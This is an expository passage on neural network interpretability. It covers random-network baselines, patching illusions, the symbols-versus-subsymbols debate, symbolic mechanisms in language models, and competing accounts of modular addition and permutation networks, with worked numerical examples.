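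Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say that the random versions "match" the trained ones. By their own significance tests, on three layers from two models, the fully trained versions explained more variance in all 30 comparisons, detected concepts better in 21 and edited facts better in 20.

The version that did best at editing also had more freedom than its description suggests. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, so training could turn a starting direction **r** into 0.8**r** + 0.6**u**, where **u** is any useful direction perpendicular to **r**. With a stricter limit of 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature would almost never lie within the permitted range, but this doesn't rule out useful partial matches.

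The comparison is still useful because it gives a better baseline than guessing. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will match a concept by luck, and even the random encoder scored 0.64. The trained autoencoder's 0.72 is much less impressive compared with that score than with the 0.5 expected from guessing. The editing test has a further weakness because researchers train a mask to choose which latents to copy, and some of the success may come from the mask, as it may from a probe.

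### One neuron with several apparent meanings

A label for a neuron or latent also depends on which texts the analyst examines. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that a neuron in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, could seem to represent one concept on one dataset and a different concept on another. They traced the illusion to the geometry of BERT's embedding space and to the narrow range of possible English sentences that common text datasets cover.

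Suppose a neuron responds both to mentions of music and to lists of figures. The sentences that activate it most might all be about musicians in a collection of biographies and about revenue in a collection of company reports. An analyst with only one of these collections would find a consistent pattern and might confirm it on new sentences from the same source. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore recommend repeating such experiments on several datasets.

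### The dispute over subspace patching

Analysts have to choose what to change in a causal intervention, although interventions seem safer than labels because they test what activations do. In subspace patching, analysts replace only the part of an activation vector that lies along certain directions. Distributed alignment search, a method that Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses gradient descent to find directions for which the patch has the predicted effect.

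Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can succeed by activating a dormant pathway, which the network does not normally use. A network with three hidden units shows how this could happen. Units 1 and 3 copy the input, unit 2 is always 0, and the output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3. Unit 1 has no connection to the output.

| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
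|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Input 1, patched from input 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The patch is along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), an equal mixture of units 1 and 2. The two runs differ by 1.41 along this direction, entirely because of unit 1. Copying that difference adds 1 to both units, and the change in unit 2 raises the output from 1 to 3. Although the network normally carries the input to the output through unit 3, which the patch didn't touch, the patch has exactly the effect we would expect if this direction carried it.

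*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) made two objections. First, even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet Makelov and colleagues' technical definition of an illusion, so their test can reject explanations they would accept. Second, the illusions Makelov and colleagues found in practice were artefacts of how they had trained and evaluated their patches. Wu and colleagues still thought the examples had advanced the field.

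Neither objection changes the arithmetic of the three-unit network, so a successful patch cannot by itself establish which route a network normally uses. The disagreement is about how to recognise misleading patches. Patching each unit separately would work here, because only unit 3 changes the output on its own, but that test would be too strict for a network in which two units must change together. Another option is to check whether the patched activations ever occur naturally. Unit 2 is never 1 on an ordinary input, which is a warning sign. It does not prove an illusion, since the Othello network predicts accurately even on impossible boards.

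### Testing an interpretation against random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of comparisons. If an analyst tests 1,000 locations and accepts any result with less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, about 50 will pass even when there is no real effect.

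Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that the study of neural networks has a similar problem. They applied ordinary methods to a version of BERT with random weights and found activations that correlated with whether film reviews were positive or negative. A probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance. Correcting for multiple comparisons would remove the weak correlations, but not effects that are well above chance yet typical of a random network.

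Their remedy is to treat an interpretation as a statistical estimate and test it against a null model, which keeps some properties of the original network but lacks the mechanism in question. The simplest null model has the same architecture and random weights. The analyst applies the whole method to the trained network and to B random ones, then calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

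If a probe is 85% accurate on the trained network, and probes on 3 of 100 random networks do at least as well, then p = 4/101, or about 0.04. A small p means random networks rarely produce such a good result. With B random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1), so 20 are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

Méloux and colleagues tried the test on three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each:

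| Property | Model | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | Every layer much better | No layer significantly better |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Large effects | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160m | Much better, even at the input | Final layers significantly better |

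For the third task, they randomised only the transformer's layers and kept its trained embeddings. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, and the output of the last random layer still accounted for about 38%. The trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones, so this test separates what the later layers added from what was already in the embeddings.

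A layer that fails the test may still contain the property. Méloux and colleagues point out that much of the information about parts of speech is already in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. A failed test means there is no evidence that training added to this information. The Othello probes did much better on this test, making far fewer errors than probes on a random network.

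The choice of null model determines what a test can reveal. Comparing the trained network with one whose weights are all random shows whether training mattered at all, and comparing it with a partly trained network shows whether the property appeared late in training. Shuffling the labels shows whether the probe could have succeeded without any real connection between the activations and the property. Méloux and colleagues do not expect exploratory work, which produces hypotheses, to pass such tests.

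They also call a comparison with random networks a low bar. In a collection of biographies, a neuron that responds to both music and figures could easily pass this test, because training probably did make it respond to musicians. The label "musicians" would still be wrong. Several incompatible explanations of the same behaviour could also pass.

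## Whether networks come to hold symbols and rules

Some researchers go beyond finding categories in a network and claim that it holds symbols and applies rules to them. Correct answers alone don't establish this, because a system can fit a rule without using it. A planet moves as Kepler's laws describe but contains no statement of them, whereas a payroll program contains a tax rule and applies it to each salary. Here, a network counts as using a rule if some of its internal states stand for the rule's variables and changing those states changes the output as the rule requires.

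### Rules as approximate descriptions

In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) argued that symbolic rules are approximate descriptions of numerical computation. In his account, many subsymbols together function as one symbol, and a single step in a symbolic program, such as fetching an item from memory, may correspond to many small numerical operations. The network satisfies many "soft" constraints at once, and the others can outweigh any one of them. Its behaviour can look as if it follows hard rules, but it will typically deviate from them.

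Suppose an output unit for the sound /s/ is active when its inputs add up to more than zero. An "e" after a "c" adds 3 to the sum, and each of four other features of the word can subtract 1. The unit's output matches the rule "c before e sounds like /s/" in every word with no more than two of those four features. In a word with all four, perhaps "cello", the sum is −1 and the unit stays off. A program that stored the rule would apply it to that word too, unless someone had written in an exception.

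Chalmers (1992), in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room*, points out that such systems follow rules, but at a level well below the level where their states have meaning. The formula for updating a unit's activation holds exactly, while the rule about "c" holds only approximately. If Smolensky is right, an analyst may describe a network quite accurately with a rule that the network doesn't contain.

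### Binding words to roles

A theory of this kind still has to explain how a network could represent "John loves Mary" differently from "Mary loves John". Adding the vectors for the two names gives the same result for both sentences. In 1990 Smolensky proposed multiplying each filler (here a name) by a vector for its role before adding:

T = **f**₁ ⊗ **r**₁ + **f**₂ ⊗ **r**₂

The symbol ⊗ denotes the tensor product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. Let John be (1, 2), Mary (3, 1), the role of lover (0.6, 0.8) and the role of loved one (0.8, −0.6). Four units can then hold either sentence:

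| Unit | John as lover | Mary as loved one | "John loves Mary" | "Mary loves John" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (first filler number × first role number) | 0.6 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 2 (first × second) | 0.8 | −1.8 | −1.0 | 1.8 |
| 3 (second × first) | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 4 (second × second) | 1.6 | −0.6 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

To find out who the lover is in "John loves Mary", we multiply by the lover's role vector again. Units 1 and 2 give 3.0 × 0.6 − 1.0 × 0.8 = 1, and units 3 and 4 give 2.0 × 0.6 + 1.0 × 0.8 = 2. The result is (1, 2), which is John. The other role vector gives (3, 1), which is Mary. This works because each role vector has a dot product of 1 with itself and 0 with the other:

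T**r**₁ = **f**₁(**r**₁·**r**₁) + **f**₂(**r**₂·**r**₁) = **f**₁

If the two roles had a dot product of 0.1 instead, the same calculation would give John plus a tenth of Mary, or (1.3, 2.1). A network could correct for this by using slightly different vectors to read out the fillers. If it didn't, its symbols would be approximate, as Smolensky's theory allows.

No single unit stands for John or for the lover. An analyst given only the four activations for "John loves Mary" could also split them into the fillers (3, 2) and (−1, 1) with the roles (1, 0) and (0, 1). We know which split is right only because we chose the roles. The stored nephews in Verschure's model had the same ambiguity.

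### The dispute over systematic thought

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that networks can't explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They called this systematicity, and explained it by supposing that thoughts, like sentences, have constituents that can change places. On their account, the symbol for Mary is the same in both thoughts, and mental processes respond to its position.

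Fodor and Pylyshyn, and later Fodor with Brian McLaughlin, argued that connectionists face a dilemma. If a network has constituents and processes that respond to their arrangement, it implements a symbol system. In that case the symbol system explains thought, and the network only runs it, as a computer's circuits run software. If the network has no such constituents, its designer could just as easily have built one that represents "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John", so it doesn't explain why thought is systematic.

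Smolensky proposed tensor products as a solution. They have constituents, since we can recover John and Mary from the four units, but the network processes the whole pattern numerically without taking it apart. He had already rejected the idea that networks were just a way to run conventional programs.

Fodor and McLaughlin replied in 1990 that these constituents don't exist in the network, so they can't cause anything. When someone writes "John loves Mary", the word "John" is on the page, but the network contains only the four sums. Fodor and McLaughlin also said that the theory has to explain why minds are systematic as a matter of course, not just show that a network can think systematically. In his later replies, Smolensky maintained that the activations cause the network's answers, while the constituents explain why those answers are right.

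Fodor and McLaughlin are right that recovering the constituent John from a pattern doesn't show that the network uses that constituent. A successful probe has the same limitation. But a constituent can affect the output without having units of its own. To put Mary in John's place, we add (Mary − John) ⊗ lover, which is (1.2, 1.6, −0.6, −0.8), to the four units. The result, (4.2, 0.6, 1.4, 0.2), is the pattern for "Mary loves Mary". If the rest of the network then answers as if Mary were the lover, the constituent has a causal role. We therefore need experiments to find out whether a trained network has constituents in this sense. Fodor and McLaughlin also demand an explanation of why systematicity is so regular, which is harder to provide because tensor products show only that a network can be systematic.

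### A network trained on logic problems

In 1995 István Berkeley, Michael Dawson and colleagues analysed a network that classified simple arguments, such as "If A then B; A; therefore B", by type and validity. The 576 arguments came from William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen and used four letters, each with or without "not". The network had 14 input units, ten hidden units and three output units.

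It used "value units", whose activation follows a bell curve, e^(−π(s − μ)²), where s is the sum of the inputs and μ is the value of s at which activation peaks. This makes them more selective than ordinary units. For example, a single value unit with two weights of 1 and μ = 1 computes exclusive or, because its activation is 1 when one input is on and 0.04 when neither or both are.

The researchers plotted each hidden unit's activation for all 576 problems. The points often fell into separate bands, and the researchers looked for features that every problem in a band shared. Berkeley (2000), in *What the #$\*%! is a Subsymbol?*, used the results to ask how subsymbols differ from symbols. The clearest case was hidden unit 8:

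| Band | Problems | Mean activation | Inputs for the connective | Connective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 192 | 0.03 | 0, 1 | or |
| B | 192 | 0.11 | 1, 1 | if … then |
| C | 192 | 0.82 | 1, 0 | not both … and |

Berkeley calls this unit a connective detector. But the designers had given the connective two input units of its own. Any hidden unit that responded only to those two inputs would have at most three levels of activation, one for each connective, even if its weights were random. The three categories were therefore built in, and training only had to keep the other 12 inputs from obscuring them. In *Connectionism Reconsidered*, Berkeley himself uses the connective as an example of a property we can know in advance that a network will need.

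Unit 3 was harder to interpret. Its largest band, with 456 problems and activations near zero, had no shared features. Another, with 86 problems and a median activation of 0.99, contained arguments in which the first letter of the first premise matched the conclusion and the second letter matched the second premise. A band of 12 problems at 0.81 shared these features, and its arguments also used "or" as the connective and had a "not" before the first letter but none in the second premise or the conclusion. One such argument is "Not A or B; B; therefore A". Every argument that fits this description is invalid, but no simple label covers the whole unit. The published counts for its three bands total 554, leaving 22 problems unaccounted for.

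Berkeley's most interesting evidence concerns modus ponens, the rule that allows us to conclude B from "if A then B" and A. All valid examples of this argument put the ten hidden units into the same combination of bands. The features of those bands included four of the five conditions in the traditional rule:

| Condition for valid modus ponens | In the network's "rule"? |
|---|---|
| The connective is "if … then" | Yes |
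| The first letter matches the second premise | Yes |
| The second letter matches the conclusion | Yes |
| The first letter and the second premise both have "not", or neither does | Yes |
| The second letter and the conclusion both have "not", or neither does | No |

Berkeley regards the missing condition as a minor difference, which he attributes to the restricted training set. But a network that checked only the other four would accept "If A then B; A; therefore not B", which someone who had learned modus ponens would reject. The evidence therefore shows that the network behaves as the rule describes on its training problems, but not that it follows the rule. Its accuracy doesn't show this either. Berkeley suggests in *Connectionism Reconsidered* that the traditional rules might be the only way to determine validity, but a truth table also determines it, without rules of inference.

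### Whether the bands are symbols

Berkeley concluded that networks like this one may be symbolic systems. He relied on Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon's definition, under which a pattern is a symbol if it can designate something. Unit 8's bands designate connectives, so they count as symbols under it. David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau also required symbols to combine with each other, and Berkeley accepted that the bands failed this stricter test. Blank, Meeden and Marshall (1991) had already observed that people usually describe symbolic and subsymbolic processing by their tendencies, not by a single defining property.

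Dawson disagreed with his former collaborator. In *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks*, Piercey and Dawson (1999) trained a network with six hidden value units to answer 312 questions about relatives in six families. For the question "Who is Victoria's father?", two of the hidden units identify the family. The activations of the other four fall into bands that mean roughly "not an aunt or uncle", "a parent of this woman", "one of certain spouses or parents" and "male". No single band identifies Victoria's father, but he is the only person in the family who fits all four. If the question is about her mother, only the last band changes.

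Piercey and Dawson argued that the bands are subsymbols because the output units combine their activations numerically instead of assembling them like words in a sentence. This held even for bands with simple labels. For example, two hidden units had bands for family 5, and the output units needed both to produce that family's code. In 2001 Dawson and Piercey extended the argument to Berkeley's logic network and added that a band may designate one thing to a researcher and something else to the output units.

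Unit 8 shows how that could happen. With an outgoing weight of 1, it would contribute 0.03 to an output unit when the connective is "or", 0.11 when it is "if … then" and 0.82 when it is "not both". The first two would have nearly the same effect on the output unit, although they are separate bands on the researchers' plot. A large weight would make the difference matter, so the plot doesn't show how many connectives unit 8 distinguishes for the rest of the network.

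Dawson and Piercey's point about numerical combination is less persuasive by itself. A digital computer combines voltages, and those voltages correspond reliably to operations on symbols. The better question is whether the network's activations do too. To test this, one could present a valid modus ponens problem, raise unit 8 from 0.11 to 0.82 and see whether the network treats the connective as "not both". A negative result would not be decisive, because unit 3 also carries some information about the connective.

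### Symbols in large language models

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) did experiments of this kind on Llama 3 70B, an open language model from Meta. They gave it two examples of a pattern made from random words and asked it to complete a third. After "cat dog cat" and "sun pen sun", for instance, "cup hat" should continue with "cup", because the examples have the form ABA. If they had the form ABB, the answer would be "hat". The model was right 95% of the time, even though the random words gave it no familiar associations to rely on.

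Yang and colleagues proposed that the model solves these problems in three stages, each using attention heads, the separate parts of an attention layer. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the last word of each example with the two before it and record its role, A or B. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" predict which role comes next. In later layers, "retrieval heads" find the word with that role in the unfinished example.

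To separate a word from its role, they compared pairs such as "cat dog cat" and "dog cat cat". Both end in "cat", but it has role A in one and role B in the other. They copied a head's output at that position from the second prompt into the first. If the head carries the role, the model's preference should move from "cup" towards "hat". They measured this with logits, the scores a model gives to possible next words before converting them into probabilities:

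effect = (hat − cup, after the patch) − (hat − cup, before the patch)

For example, if "hat" went from 4 points behind "cup" to 1 point ahead, the effect would be 5. Relatively few heads had large effects, and they appeared in the predicted layers and positions. Removing the highest-scoring heads of any of the three kinds soon reduced the probability of the correct answer to almost zero. When the researchers removed the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers instead, they had to remove nearly all of them to do similar damage.

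In the induction stage, the experiments may have given a symbolic interpretation to some components that were already known. A head's score as a symbolic induction head correlated at only 0.13 with its score as an ordinary induction head, which finds an earlier copy of a token and attends to whatever followed it. But the symbolic score correlated at 0.82 with a measure of how much a head contributes to "function vectors", which other researchers had already identified as representations of the task in a prompt.

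This is good evidence that the model follows the rule at least approximately, because changing the role changes the answer even though the word stays the same. The removal experiments are weaker evidence, because the lowest-scoring heads may do little on any task. It would help to know whether removing the high-scoring heads also damages unrelated abilities. Yang and colleagues also found that the outputs of the first two kinds of head still contained some information about the particular words, so the variables are not perfectly abstract. They are closer to Smolensky's approximate symbols than to Fodor and Pylyshyn's exact ones. In the published version, the evidence was strong for models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families but equivocal for GPT-2.

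### The same answers with and without the rule

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks from scratch on a similar task, with one example instead of two. To test for an abstract role, they averaged the activations at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts and did the same for ABB. They then took a new ABA prompt and replaced one average with the other in every layer:

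**z** ← **z** − **e**ₐ + **e**ᵦ

This is the same kind of edit as putting Mary in John's place. The averages come from many different tokens, so the edit can't supply the right answer to any particular prompt. The network must combine the new role with the tokens in the prompt. Li and Webb's "flip rate" is the share of prompts on which the answer switched to the one the other rule would give.

| Training data | Flip rate |
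|---|---|
| Any token can be A or B | 98% |
| Every token is always A or always B | Near 0% |
| 2 rules, 50 tokens | 0% |
| 2 rules, 100 tokens | 5% |
| 10 rules, 100 tokens | 95% |
| 2 rules, 500 tokens or more | Close to 100% |

All these networks reached about 95% accuracy or better on new prompts that resembled their training data. In the second row, a network could succeed without comparing any tokens. If "cat" was always an A during training, an example that ends in "cat" must have the form ABA, so separate lists of A tokens and B tokens are enough. Li and Webb then swapped the two lists at test time. Networks trained with 100 tokens and fixed roles failed, while those trained with 100 tokens and free roles still did well. With much larger vocabularies, even networks trained with fixed roles passed.

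Two networks with the same architecture and nearly the same accuracy can therefore differ in whether they follow the rule. A high flip rate is good evidence that a network follows it, but a low one is less conclusive, because the network might represent the role at another position or in a form that an average doesn't capture. Networks with small vocabularies first solved the task without the abstract role, and their flip rate rose sharply only after much more training.

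The results partly support Fodor and McLaughlin, since nothing in the architecture guaranteed a systematic solution. The variety of the data made most of the difference, because it left less room for shortcuts, and architecture mattered much less. Yang and colleagues had wondered how much the transformer's built-in way of comparing tokens contributed to the symbolic mechanism, but a plain MLP with no attention reached a flip rate of 100% in all five of Li and Webb's runs.

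This answers the question for only part of the mechanism. The small transformers had symbol abstraction heads, but they selected the answer by gradually rotating the activations at the last position instead of using induction and retrieval heads. The role in this task is also a choice between two options, which is enough for a variable but far from the ability to combine symbols freely that Touretzky and Pomerleau required.

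### Chains of variables

A stricter test requires a network to use one variable to find another. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer with 37.8 million parameters on 450,000 short programs. Each had 16 lines such as "k=2", "j=k" and "w=j", and a last line naming the variable whose value the network had to give. To find w, the network has to follow three links, from w to j to k to 2. Finding the answer took up to four links, and the programs included other chains as distractions.

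Accuracy improved in stages. At first the network learned only to answer with a digit, and was right about 12% of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 56% when it learned to favour numbers on the first two lines. This shortcut worked because the program generator tended to put the starting values of long chains near the top. A researcher who looked only at the correct answers at this stage might have thought the network had partly learned to follow chains, when it had mostly learned a regularity built into the data. Much later, accuracy rose to over 99.9% on programs the network hadn't seen.

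To find out how the trained network worked, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of a chain, ran the network on the altered program, and copied activations from that run into a run on the original program. This copying, called patching, succeeded if the network answered with the new number. In programs where the shortcut would fail, the positions where patching succeeded followed the chain of assignments. In "w=j; j=k; k=2", information about the 2 moves to the "k" in "j=k", then to the "j" in "w=j", and finally to the question. Attention heads in layers 6 and 7 carried it across the first link, and other heads in layers 7 to 9 carried it across the second and third. One head in layer 8 worked on both later links.

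In these cases the network follows the rule, because the stored value moves from variable to variable as the program requires, and replacing it changes the answer accordingly. But the network still used its shortcut when the answer was on the first line and the chain had two or more links. In those programs, the number moved almost directly to the position of the answer in an early layer. Wu and colleagues concluded that the network had built its general method on top of the shortcut, and that it overrides the shortcut only when necessary.

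Defenders of symbolic theories could say that this network simply implements a symbol system, as the first half of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma allows. That fairly describes how it handles many programs, although nobody designed the implementation. But the symbolic account is incomplete, because the network doesn't always follow the chain. Its answers almost always match the rule's, but for some programs it reaches them by a route that the rule doesn't describe.

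## When several algorithms fit the same network

The transformer that traced variables through short programs found some answers by following the assignments and others by a shortcut. Researchers could tell which method it had used because the two ran through different parts of the network. Identifying the algorithm is often harder, because several may match both a network's answers and much of what researchers find inside it. Modular addition is the standard test case for this problem.

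### Addition on a circle

Modular addition keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number, the modulus. For example, 3 + 5 = 8, and dividing 8 by 7 leaves 1, so 3 + 5 = 1 modulo 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add pairs of numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs as training data. Each number had its own input unit, so the inputs contained no information about the numbers' order or size.

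The algorithm the researchers found has three steps. The first places each number n on a circle, at the point (cos(wn), sin(wn)). For a modulus of 7, w is 2πk/7, where k is a whole number called the frequency. If k = 1, adding 1 to n moves the point a seventh of a turn around the circle, so 3 is at (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 is at (−0.22, −0.97).

The second step adds the two angles by using trigonometric identities:

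cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = 0.62

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb) = 0.78

The point (0.62, 0.78) is the position of the number 1, because eight steps around a circle of seven end one step past the start. The third step gives each possible answer c a score, using another identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The score is highest when c is the correct answer. With one circle, however, the lead is small, because 0 and 2 are close to 1. Adding the scores from circles with other frequencies makes the lead much larger:

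| Possible answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 3 or 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 4 or 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Sums of the predicted cosines explained 95% of the variance in its output scores. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the network's predictions worse, while removing everything else reduced its loss by 70%. When they removed the ten hidden-layer directions that carried the sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 expected from guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

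During training, the same network gave the same correct answers in two ways. For about the first 1,400 passes through the training data, it memorised the training pairs. Over the next 8,000 passes, its performance on those pairs barely changed, but removing the five frequencies reduced that performance more and more. The trigonometric algorithm was therefore gradually replacing the memorised answers. Accuracy on new pairs rose sharply only afterwards, as training removed what was left of the memorised solution.

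### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this algorithm the Clock and described an alternative, the Pizza. The Clock has to multiply numbers that depend on a by numbers that depend on b, and attention can help with this. Zhong and colleagues also trained a transformer with constant attention, in which the two inputs always had equal weight. It still learned to add modulo 59, apparently by using the Pizza.

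The Pizza also starts by placing the numbers on a circle, but then averages the two points. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the average is (−0.56, −0.27), which is inside the circle in the direction of 4, halfway between 3 and 5. The pair 0 and 1 has the same sum modulo 7, and its average lies in the opposite direction. All pairs with the same sum have averages on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line, not which side of the centre the point is on.

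Absolute values make this possible. If the average is (x, y), the network can calculate approximately

α = |x| − |y| = 0.56 − 0.27 = 0.29

β = (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 = 0.59 − 0.21 = 0.38

Reversing the signs of x and y changes neither result. The point (0.29, 0.38) lies at an angle of about 53 degrees, close to the number 1 at 51 degrees. Its dot product with each answer's position is highest for 1, at 0.48, followed by 2, at 0.31. This is the simplest version, and the trained networks used a more complicated approximation. These networks can easily compute absolute values because their hidden units use the ReLU activation function, which sets negative values to zero, and |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

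The two algorithms give the same answers but with different confidence. In the Pizza, the correct answer's score is approximately the Clock's score multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. For four sums that equal 1 modulo 7, with one circle at k = 1, the scores would be:

| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
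| 0 + 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 3 + 5 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 2 + 6 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the algorithms apart. They calculated a number between 0 and 1 that is low if the correct answer's score depends mainly on the gap between the inputs. It was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for one with ordinary attention. When they kept only one circle in the first network's input vectors, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the network's output scores, and the Clock formula explained 75%. An analyst who had tested only the Clock formula might have accepted 75% as a reasonable result for an imperfect network.

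When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention, networks switched quite abruptly from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Many networks seemed to use neither algorithm. Of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy on new pairs, only 34% arranged the numbers on circles. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers did not work out how those networks added.

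### Whether the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that both kinds of network use the same algorithm. They downloaded two of Zhong and colleagues' trained networks, examined the sums that reach the hidden units before the ReLU, and grouped the units by frequency. In both networks, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance within a group, and the points formed a filled disc. Averaging pairs of points on a circle, as the Pizza algorithm does, produces this shape, so the supposed Clock network also showed the Pizza pattern.

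They also proved what shape the points form when each unit's input is a wave in a plus a wave in b. The points form a disc if the two waves always have the same phase, meaning that they peak at the same number, and a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, if the phases are independent. Neither shape is the Clock's circle, on which all pairs with the same sum occupy a single point. Among hundreds of trained networks, those with either type of attention nearly always had matching phases. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

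This is strong evidence against the claim that attention places the sum on a circle before the hidden layer. It is much weaker evidence against Nanda and colleagues' original account, because they found the sine and cosine of the sum in the activations after the ReLU. Two networks with the same geometry at one stage can also use it differently at the next, so the shared disc doesn't explain why one network's final scores depended so much more on the gap between the inputs.

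A less precise description can also cover both algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) compare the networks' method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from several remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The networks do something similar even when the modulus is prime and has no smaller factors to use. In the table of scores for 3 + 5, frequency 1 favours the answers 0, 1 and 2, frequency 2 favours 1, 4 and 5, and frequency 3 favours 1, 3 and 6, so 1 is the only answer favoured by all three.

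McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed for a clear lead grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained followed this pattern. They regard the Clock and the Pizza as two ways to carry out one abstract algorithm, just as two programs can search a road network in the same order but store their lists differently. That is reasonable, but the abstract description doesn't predict that 2 + 6 will be harder than 4 + 4, so whether the Clock and the Pizza count as the same algorithm depends on which differences we want the description to capture.

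Mathematical tools can also make an algorithm look more complicated than it is. Networks that learned modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency, which researchers took to mean that their method was less interpretable. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to analyzing the networks with a Fourier transform suited to addition. With the transform suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies matter, and the network appears to turn multiplication into addition using logarithms. Modulo 7, for instance, 4 is 3⁴ and 5 is 3⁵, so adding the exponents gives 4 × 5 = 3⁹. Since 3⁶ = 1, this equals 3³, which is 6.

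### Conflicting accounts of permutation networks

Modular addition is a group operation, a way of combining two elements of a set to get a third. Combining two permutations, or shuffles, is another. There are 120 ways to shuffle five objects, and doing one after another always has the same effect as a single shuffle from those 120.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm that works for any finite group. It represents each element as a matrix, so that multiplying the matrices for two elements gives the matrix for their combination. The network multiplies the matrices for a and b, then multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for each possible answer c. The score for each c is the sum of the resulting matrix's diagonal entries, which is highest when that matrix is the identity, as it is for the correct c. For modular addition, the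 matrices are rotations and the score is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the trigonometric algorithm is a special case.

In a network trained on the 120 shuffles, two sets of matrices explained 85% of the variance in the output scores. Using only this approximation reduced the loss by 70%. Chughtai and colleagues found that networks with different random starting weights learned different sets of matrices, but they believed that all the networks used the same general algorithm.

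Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and reached a different conclusion. They found that hidden units sorted shuffles into sets called cosets, such as all the shuffles that move an object from one particular place to another. For example, a unit might detect whether two shuffles together move an object from its starting place to a target. The first shuffle moves the object to one of five places and contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 to the unit, depending on the place. The second shuffle moves whatever is in one of those five places to the target and contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on that place. The contributions add up to zero only if the two places are the same, which means that the object reaches the target. Enough units of this kind can together identify the combined shuffle.

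Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the simple case of whether a shuffle is even or odd. They argued that their account also explained most of the earlier evidence, because scores based on shared cosets correlate with scores based on matrices. They also ran interventions on 128 networks. Reversing the sign of one shuffle's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, but reversing both had no effect, as expected if the contributions have to cancel. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value reduced the loss, which the matrix account did not predict.

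In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) showed that these interventions were weaker evidence than they seemed. They ran the same interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be right, and the results went in the same direction. Every network they examined had the regularities that both earlier papers described, but neither paper had fully explained how the units worked together. In Wu and colleagues' account, the matrices move a small set of vectors onto one another, much as rotating a tetrahedron moves its corners, and each unit handles one pair of these vectors.

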